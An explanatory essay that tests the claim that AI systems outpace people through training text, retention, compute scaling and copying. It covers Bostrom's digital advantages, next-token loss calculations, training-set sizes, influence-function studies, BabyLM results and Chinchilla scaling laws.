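# Scaling and copying human capability in AI systems: training text, memory, computing power and their limits

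## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers build one by training it to predict an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Training produces a very large file of numbers that any sufficiently powerful computer can run. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

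Many researchers argue that AI systems can grow in ways that people cannot. A person learns from a few decades of reading, talk and experience, forgets much of it, has a brain that stays about the same size, and cannot pass on everything they have learned to anyone else. A model can learn from more text than anyone could read in hundreds of lifetimes, and it retains a good deal of that text. It becomes more capable when its developers give it more computing power, and they can copy the finished model exactly and run the copies side by side. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this argument in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They list memory, speed and lossless copying among the advantages of digital systems, and argue that all of these grow with computing power, so that the gap between people and machines widens.

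The argument bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Reading: models learn from far more text than a person can read.
2. Retention: they keep much of what they read.
3. Scaling: more compute, meaning more calculation, makes them more capable.
4. Copying: whoever holds a finished model can copy it at will.

Any of these claims could be true while another was false. A model might be trained on everything and retain little of it. More computing power might raise capability for years and then stop helping, even though models could still be copied. Copying might be easy but nearly worthless if ten thousand copies of a mediocre worker all made the same mistake.

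They also differ in how open they are to dispute. Reading can mostly be measured by counting. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes Dolma, a public collection of English training text that holds three trillion tokens, or more than two trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 17,000 years to finish it. Scaling is much harder to settle because it includes a forecast.

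### Where the argument comes from

The copying claim is much older than language models. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, recounts that the economist Robin Hanson was writing about copyable minds in 1994. Hanson argued that whichever mind would work for the lowest wage would be copied until nobody wanted another worker of that type. Sotala compares copying a digital mind with raising a child, who takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and costs American parents $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. A digital mind costs nothing to copy beyond access to the hardware that runs it, so the available hardware limits how many digital minds there can be.

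The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that each new copy of an artificial intellect could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. He added that human-level machine intelligence did not seem imminent. His 2014 book of the same name expanded the idea into a list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints in full.

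Half of Bostrom's list concerns hardware. Computing elements switch faster than neurons and exchange signals faster. The skull limits a brain to somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory holds four or five items at a time, and by one estimate an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, and processors do not tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades as brains do.

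The other half concerns software. An experimenter can try out changes to a program far more easily than changes to a living brain (editability). An owner can make as many faithful copies as the hardware will hold, whereas a human newborn is helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned (duplicability). Copies could share a single goal and avoid the frictions of human groups. Designers could add specialised modules for tasks such as engineering, much as evolution equipped people for vision. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases every hour, so that each had whatever any of them had learned (memory sharing). Bostrom added that memory sharing requires the minds to store what they know in a common format, so it would not work between just any two machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since based a wider comparison of digital and biological learning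 on the fact that the same model can run on different hardware. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes this as making the model immortal.

None of the ten advantages is about learning from text. Bostrom was reasoning about hypothetical minds, some of them scanned human brains, and his example of editability is adding neurons to part of a simulated cortex. The claim about reading came later, with language models. They also made editability look like less of an advantage than it did in 2014. A developer can easily change any number in a model's file, but it is harder to know which number to change. Sotala had already pointed out that a mind would need to understand its own architecture before it could tell which modifications were sensible.

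The argument about scaling draws on the history of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, attributes long-run gains in AI capability to large increases in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reach the same performance with less computation. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, connects scaling to copying. He expects that the machines used to train a very capable model could later run millions of copies of it, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

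### Clock speed and thinking speed

Bostrom's comparison of speeds is the most quoted item on the list and the easiest to misread. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times the neuron's rate.

A digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Bostrom concluded only that a brain, which has time for only about a hundred sequential steps a second, has to do most of its work in parallel and cannot quickly perform a calculation that needs a long chain of steps. A tick and a firing also involve different amounts of work. A processor may only add or multiply a few numbers in one tick, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows for this by supposing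 that a thousand transistor operations do the work of one neural operation. On Bostrom's figures, that cuts the ratio to ten thousand, though nobody measured the thousand used in this estimate.

Adding processors helps only so far. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from splitting a job among many processors. If a fraction f of the job can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

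1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine tenths of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors can finish it about 9.9 times faster than one. No number of processors can make it ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still has to happen in order. A similar limit applies to language models, because a model normally writes one token after another, and each token requires arithmetic with a large share of the numbers in the file. Extra hardware may still make it possible to work on a larger problem in the same time or follow more lines of thought at once.

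Amodei estimates that a future powerful AI would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that slow software or the physical world might limit it further. The ratio of clock speeds is between a hundred thousand and a million times larger than that. His estimate is loose, because later in the same essay he describes AI systems as running hundreds of times faster than people, and then as taking ten actions for every human one.

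Digital hardware also has drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, as in brains, could in principle use less energy. They also report an argument by the researcher Neil Lawrence that people benefit from narrow channels of communication. Because humans can take in and pass on so little information, he argues, they have to form deep models of the world and of one another, whereas a machine that can take in everything may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether it is enough.

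### How a model learns from one sentence

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The model is made up of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the tokens it has just read into a prediction. At first the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token of a vast text.

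Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence opening "So long and thanks for all". Say the model has read "So long and thanks for" and must predict the next token. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To keep the example small, the textbook allows only four: "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

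P("all") = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 3.32 / 7.49 ≈ 0.44

The other three tokens get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The true next token is "all". The penalty for this prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

penalty = −ln P(true token)

With a probability of 0.44, the penalty is about 0.8. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.5, the penalty would have been 0.69. At 0.01 it would have been 4.61, nearly seven times as much. The penalty is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

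The penalty uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. If two successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the pair has a probability of 0.005. Its penalty is −ln 0.005, or 5.30, which is the sum of the two tokens' penalties, 0.69 and 4.61. Minimizing the total penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the probability the model gives to the training text. The average penalty per token is called the loss, which researchers track during training, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.61 corresponds to a choice among a hundred.

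The program then works backwards through the model to find, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect is easiest to see by adjusting the four scores directly. For the true token, the slope of the penalty is its probability minus one, here −0.56; for each of the others, it is that token's probability. Moving every score against its slope, by half the slope's size, raises "all" from 1.2 to about 1.48 and lowers the other three. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.54, and the penalty falls to about 0.6. In real training, the program changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps, and averages over many tokens at a time.

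The program then supplies the true token, whatever the model predicted, and the model predicts the one after it. Nobody has to mark the answers because the text contains them, so developers can use trillions of tokens. Good prediction also takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is". A model that predicts the next token well here has picked up some arithmetic.

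### From a trained model to running copies

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as being helpful. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves by training it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

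Running the finished model is called inference. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, or close to them. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change during inference. The context window, which has a limited length, holds everything the model can use directly, including the user's request and the model's own output so far.

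A model therefore keeps information in two places. Its weights store what it learned in training, which lasts and is the same in every copy. Each copy also has a context window, which holds what that copy picks up during a task, and this information disappears when the task ends unless someone saves it. Jurafsky and Martin call the temporary improvement that comes from this information "in-context learning." The retention claim is mainly about the weights.

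Copying can likewise cover the weights, the memory state, or both. A developer who duplicates only the weights gets a new instance with the original's training but none of its recent experience. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a computer can also save and duplicate the memory state of a running system, so that the copy keeps that experience too. Copies with identical weights can still produce different work, because their context windows may contain different text and the random choice of tokens can lead to different outputs.

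Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. (Some older papers write FLOPS for operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the size of a job.) Developers can use extra FLOP for a larger model, more training text, more reinforcement learning, or letting a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers. The scaling claim can refer to any of these, and the gains follow a different pattern for each.

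### Two meanings of "distilling"

People sometimes say that a language model distils human knowledge, meaning that training on a large body of human work compresses some of the skill behind that work into the model's weights. The description is fair, but specialists seldom use the word this way. Coyne (2025), in *Mnemonic infidelity*, looked for a book or article that described training a large language model as distillation and had not yet found one. He found the term used mainly for methods of shrinking an existing model.

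In the technical sense, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. Coyne's example of shrinking is quantisation, which stores the same model's weights less precisely, whereas distillation trains a second model with its own weights.

The two senses differ in the source a model learns from and in what that source provides. Human text shows a model only the token the writer chose. A teacher model can supply its probability for every candidate token, and it can produce new examples on any subject for as long as someone pays for the computing. It also passes on its own errors, which may differ from people's.

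## What does a model learn from trillions of words?

Developers of openly released models usually publish how much text they trained on, and recent figures far exceed Dolma's three trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 15.5 trillion. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion in 119 languages and dialects, twice as many tokens as the company collected for its previous generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger.

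Training sets were much smaller a few years ago. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) assumes about 0.24 tokens per byte of ordinary prose, so GPT-2's text came to roughly 10 billion tokens. In 2022, the training set for OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, had about 180 billion. Qwen3's is 200 times the size of OPT's.

Fifteen trillion tokens is a fair round number for a current model. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without pause gets through some 131 million words a year, and so would need about 86,000 years. The same sum for individual models gives:

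| Model | Year | Training text (tokens) | Years to read it without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10 billion | 55 |
| OPT | 2022 | about 180 billion | 1,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 88,000 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 205,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 188,000 |

Someone who read for two hours every day for sixty years would finish about 660 million words, or 1/17,000 of the 11 trillion.

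These conversions are rough because three quarters of a word per token is an average for English, and each developer's tokenizer cuts text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, gives a total of 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and more than 15 trillion for the same text with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A total can also count a document more than once if the developer repeats it. Some totals include more than text. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports 45 trillion tokens for Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines, but that figure combines text, images, audio and video.

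Companies that keep their models closed disclose less. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content, but the top band for text on the form is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI (2026) selected that band for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does the same for Claude Opus 5. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 would fall in the same band, so readers cannot tell from the form whether the closed models learned from more text than the open ones. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by the Irish research group AIAL, grades these summaries and gives both companies' documents a D+ for usefulness. AIAL could not find summaries for 46 other models that it thinks need one.

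### Why prediction takes more than counting words

A crude way to predict the next word is to count which word most often follows the last few. Three short completions show how well this works.

- "The tallest mountain in the world is Mount" (Everest)
- "The keys to the old cabinet" (are, rather than is)
- "(7 − 4) × 7 =" (21)

Counting may well be enough to produce "Everest", because the web repeats that sentence so often, but it stops working when the wording changes. "No peak on Earth rises higher than Mount" may appear nowhere in the training text, and a model can complete it only if it has connected the name to the fact rather than to one string of words.

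In the second example, the word just before the gap is "cabinet", and "is" follows "cabinet" more often than "are" does, so counting gives the wrong verb. To get the verb right, a model has to identify "keys" as the subject and ignore "cabinet". Counting fails in the third example because there are almost a billion problems of the form (a − b) × c with whole numbers from 1 to 999, and most of them have never been written down. A procedure that subtracts and then multiplies works for all of them.

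Training favours the better method because it penalises poor predictions. When "are" is correct, a model that gives "are" and "is" a probability of 0.5 each incurs a penalty of 0.69, while a model that finds the subject and gives "are" 0.95 incurs 0.05. This difference recurs at every such verb in trillions of tokens, so training repeatedly adjusts the weights in ways that help the model track the subject.

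That pressure does not guarantee that a model learns the right rule. If a shortcut works for nearly every sentence in the training text, it removes most of the penalty, and with it most of the pressure to learn the rule. Anthropic says in a public notice about training that its models "identify general patterns" and do not store text as a database would. Researchers have to check whether models rely on general patterns for any particular task, and also how much text they do store, which a later section covers.

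### Tracing answers back to documents

One way to check is to trace a model's answers back to the training documents they depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 that require simple mathematical reasoning: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. They then sampled 5 million documents from the training data, each 512 tokens long, and estimated how much each document had contributed to each answer.

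The sure method would be to delete one document, train the model again from scratch and see what changed. Nobody can afford to do that millions of times. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the outcome from the finished model:

influence of document x = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(x) lists how that loss would change if each weight rose slightly. H describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would have moved if training had put a little more emphasis on the document. ∇f, the slope of the answer's log-probability, converts that movement into a change in that log-probability. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

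H is too large to compute for models with billions of weights, so the team approximated it. They tested the approximation on a smaller problem, where they could retrain the model. Removing the documents with the highest influence from a model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

The models relied on different kinds of document for facts and for reasoning. For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For the larger model, which got more obscure questions, it did so for 30%. For the reasoning questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the team found them in documents that ranked lower.

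The documents that ranked high for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. Pages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the models mostly relied on different documents for each factual question. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared among the highest-ranked documents ten times as often as expected by chance.

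The models may still have retrieved their answers, because the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens and could have missed rare pages that supplied them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the shared pattern of influence mostly disappeared, although some of it seemed to come from the way documents lay out their steps. The bigger limitation is that documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The results are therefore evidence that the models learned reusable procedures for particular kinds of problem, which goes well beyond retrieval but falls well short of a general ability to reason.

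Newer experiments instead choose the training data and observe its effects. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training models on particular kinds of sequence generated by simple algorithms strengthened particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training a model on such sequences before the usual training on language, code or mathematics improves what it learns afterwards, including in larger models. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so any benefit has to come from their structure. This fits what Ruis and colleagues found, though the experiments used procedures in a pure form that is rare on web pages.

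### What the written record leaves out

A training set of this size lets one model learn from the written work of a vast number of people, including scientific papers, working software, legal rulings, translations and repair guides. Developers also work to find more text. Anthropic lists among its sources web pages from its own crawler and from public archives, licensed and private collections, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, text generated by other models, and physical texts the company acquired. Alibaba gained trillions of tokens for Qwen3 by running text-recognition software on large numbers of PDF documents, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

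Much of what people know is still missing from the training text. Some of it is written down but inaccessible. Anthropic says its crawler does not bypass paywalls or password protection, so hospital records, internal company reports and most correspondence are left out unless somebody licenses them. Other knowledge is physical, such as what a stripped thread feels like, which a mechanic learns by hand even when a manual gives the correct torque for the bolt.

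Finished work also omits the attempts that led to it, such as the failed approaches to a proof or the debugging of a program. This matters more if Ruis and colleagues are right that models learn to reason from documents that show the steps, because most documents don't. The coding sessions on Anthropic's list are valuable partly because they record the attempts along with the result.

A model can also learn skills that people cannot explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and economists call such knowledge tacit. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, treat it as the defining feature of knowledge work. It stays with the individuals who have it because they acquire it through repeated practical successes and failures. Conventional software could not take over this kind of work because a programmer had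 to state every rule. A language model learns from examples instead, and Ide and Talamàs quote the economist David Autor, who writes that AI "gains mastery without explicit instruction". It can pick up patterns that no lawyer or support agent ever put into words if it sees enough contracts or replies to angry customers. The skill is then stored in the model's weights, which a machine can use but people cannot read.

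Ide and Talamàs start from this assumption in their economic model and do not try to measure how much tacit skill a language model has. The argument is most convincing where the skill produces text, because the judgement that went into a contract affects its wording. It is weaker where the skill leaves no written record, and they put manual work such as caregiving and construction in a separate category, "Physical AI", that robots may master in future. They also describe people acquiring tacit knowledge from failures as well as successes, which raises a further difficulty because people publish far fewer of their failures. Training by trial and error can supply some of what is missing, because it lets a model make its own mistakes.

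### How much text does grammar need?

Children learn grammar from far fewer words. By the age of five, a child has heard roughly 50 million words and processes grammar much as an adult does, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Fifteen trillion tokens contain about 225,000 times as many words.

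That ratio overstates how badly models learn, though it is often taken as a measure of it. A five-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows nothing about tax law or organic chemistry, while a model's trillions of training tokens cover many languages and both of these subjects. A fairer comparison would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters, then test it on what children learn.

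The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million on a smaller track. At the rate implied by the figure of 50 million, that is about ten years of listening, or one year for the smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%.

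The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues scored 81% on BLiMP after learning from 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, so most of the grammar that BLiMP tests comes from the first 10 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries scored about the same on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had learned from vastly more text. On a set of broader language-understanding tasks, the entries fell short of both Llama and people.

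Models do worse on harder grammar, such as turning "The boy who is eating is hungry" into a question. A learner who moves the first "is" to the front gets "Is the boy who eating is hungry?", a mistake that linguists have long argued children do not make. The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Linguists have focused on cases like this because everyday speech to children contains few clear examples of them. On a test built around such cases, a small model of the GPT-2 design scored 65% after training on 10 million words. On forming questions, it barely beat guessing with every corpus under 100 million words that the researchers tried.

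Models trained on little text also lag in world knowledge. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the 2026 challenge, which is under way and adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry on the 100-million-word track that beats the standard GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. When its developers submitted the paper, the entry also had the track's best score on a test of basic world knowledge, but that score was 59.54, and guessing gets about 50. Grammar recurs in every sentence, whereas a given fact may come up once in a million sentences or never, so a small body of text teaches grammar much better than facts.

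The grammar results do not seem to be limited to English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) presents a French model that scored 85.97% on a grammar test for Quebec French. In May 2026, the best BLiMP score on the challenge's leaderboard for any of the multilingual track's three languages was 80.75%. An entry in the Strict track, which has a 100-million-word limit, achieved that score in English. The French and English tests differ too much for a close comparison.

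All of these scores make the models look better than they should in one respect. Since 2025 the rules have let entrants train on the same text up to ten times, so a model on the larger track can process a billion words, counting repeats, which is twenty times what a child has heard by age five. The organisers defend this by saying that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating remembering as equivalent to a second reading.

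### Is something missing, or is there room to improve?

A child may have advantages that a count of words leaves out. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the speech children hear is compatible with endlessly many grammars, and that they settle on the right one because innate constraints rule out most of the others. On this view, evolution has done some of the training in advance. But the human genome is too small to hold anything like a library. Its three billion or so base pairs, at two bits each, come to less than a gigabyte, while 15 trillion tokens of text fill about 60,000 gigabytes. Genes could still supply a good way of learning, and even a few well-chosen constraints could greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

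Children also see, touch and interact. Parents point at things, follow a child's gaze and react to what the child says. BabyLM has tried adding pictures, and so far they have not helped. Only one team entered the 2025 track for text with images, and its model scored below the organisers' existing models, which did worse on language tasks than the best text-only models. These results show only that captioned photographs, converted into numbers by a ready-made vision system, did not make up for missing words. They do not settle whether the senses help with learning language. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the vision system held the models back.

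Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and current language models learn in different ways. Their main evidence is that the kind of text hardly matters to the models. Small GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If the models learned as children do, one would expect speech to suit them better than encyclopedia articles, or at least to make some difference. More text did not always help either. In one study they review, models failed at forming questions after 50 million words much as they had after 10 million. This suggests that current methods lack something that children have. Bazin and colleagues do not say what it is, and they add that the results do not establish an innate grammar.

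Other results suggest that the methods are wasteful and that better ones could recover much of the difference. Trained on 100 million words, the plain GPT-2 design scores 75% on BLiMP, compared with 86% for GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. In the 2025 challenge, changes to the model's design or training objective helped most, and on the text-only tracks extra computing power was not strongly related to the score. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 winner on the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, reached 63.0. On the 10-million-word track, the new winner was ahead, 58.3 to 57.3.

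The two explanations are compatible, since finding a missing ingredient would itself be a large improvement. But until one is found, they lead to different expectations. If ordinary refinements keep working, developers can get more out of the text they already have, which would matter a great deal if new text ran short. If they don't, models will still need huge amounts of data for each new subject. This is tolerable for a subject with plenty of text, because the developer pays for the training once and every copy has the result. It is a handicap in a new branch of science, or in a firm whose staff have never written down their methods.

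Large models can partly get around this by learning from a few examples in the context window, but that ability itself takes a lot of training text to develop. Charpentier and colleagues could not get it to work reliably in BabyLM models, and they cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 40 to 75 times as many words as a child hears by the age of five.

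## How does performance grow with model size, data and compute?

A developer planning a training run mainly chooses the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, which together determine how much compute the run needs. Large runs are usually too expensive to repeat, so developers first train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they want. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. They are the most precise evidence that more compute improves models, but they predict loss, and a model's abilities don't improve evenly as loss falls.

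### The compute bill

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Each weight is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to make a prediction.

Training also has to work backwards through the model. For each weight, this takes two more multiply-and-add steps. One finds how the loss depends on that weight, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N FLOP, which brings the total to 6N per token. For D tokens, the compute is

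C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule to compare training runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need almost 19,000 years to do the same work.

The rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another across the context window. This was a small share of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied, which had windows of 1,024 tokens, but the share grows with window length. In some models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the weights that a token uses.

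### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the resulting losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The researchers fit the five constants E, A, B, α and β to the data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks the corresponding term by the same proportion. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the size term, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to two billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion.

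E is the average penalty that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty left even for an ideal predictor. Suppose that after "She painted the door", half of all writers continue with "blue" and half with "green". The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "blue" 0.9 and "green" 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, which averages 1.20. More training cannot bring the average below 0.69, because the preceding text does not determine which word comes next.

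E is the level at which the fitted curve appears to flatten. It can't be measured directly, and it changes with the kind of text and how the tokenizer splits it.

### How the advice changed

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect. The researchers noted that the loss would have to level off before reaching zero, but their formulas had no term E for this irreducible loss.

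"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

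Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that such models were much too large for their compute budgets. During training, a schedule gradually shrinks the adjustments to the weights, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would reach, which skewed the team's comparison between size and data. Many of the team's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters. When Hoffmann's group matched each schedule to the length of its run, they found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

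"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its predictions by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. This is strong evidence that earlier large models had too many parameters and too little training text for their compute, though it rests on a single pair of large models.

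The formula itself still had a problem. Its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and Chinchilla's own design. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated by recovering 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding had made things worse: printing β as 0.28 in place of 0.2849 shifted the data term by about 13%. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Their refit brings the advice back to about 20 tokens per parameter:

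L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction raised E, the estimated floor on loss, from 1.69 to 1.82 using part of the same data, so claims to know how close today's models are to that floor deserve some suspicion.

Researchers are still revising the method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most popular way of estimating the best split of compute between model size and data, which fits a parabola to the losses of different-sized models trained with equal compute. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's formula with Kaplan's idea that the effects of size and data interact instead of adding up. The combined formula improves predictions of losses outside the fitted range in most of the paper's tests. The error on the most distant predictions fell by five sixths in one test but barely changed in another.

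### What ten times the compute buys

With a fixed budget, a larger model means less text. The best split is the point at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the refitted constants, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.3 times larger and train it on 3.1 times as much text. For a budget of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to Chinchilla's, the best choice is 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.080 + 0.076 = 1.973. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

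| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above E | Total loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^22 | 23 billion | 0.44 trillion | 0.235 | 2.053 | |
| 6 × 10^23 | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 | 0.079 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 782 billion | 12.8 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so each step reduces the loss by less than the one before. The last step in the table takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first but reduces the loss by less than half as much. Halving the loss above E takes about 49 times the compute.

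These figures extrapolate the curve well beyond the models used to fit it, which had at most about 16 billion parameters. The bottom rows are best read as an illustration of the formula.

### Why developers train small models for longer

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token processed or generated. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more text.

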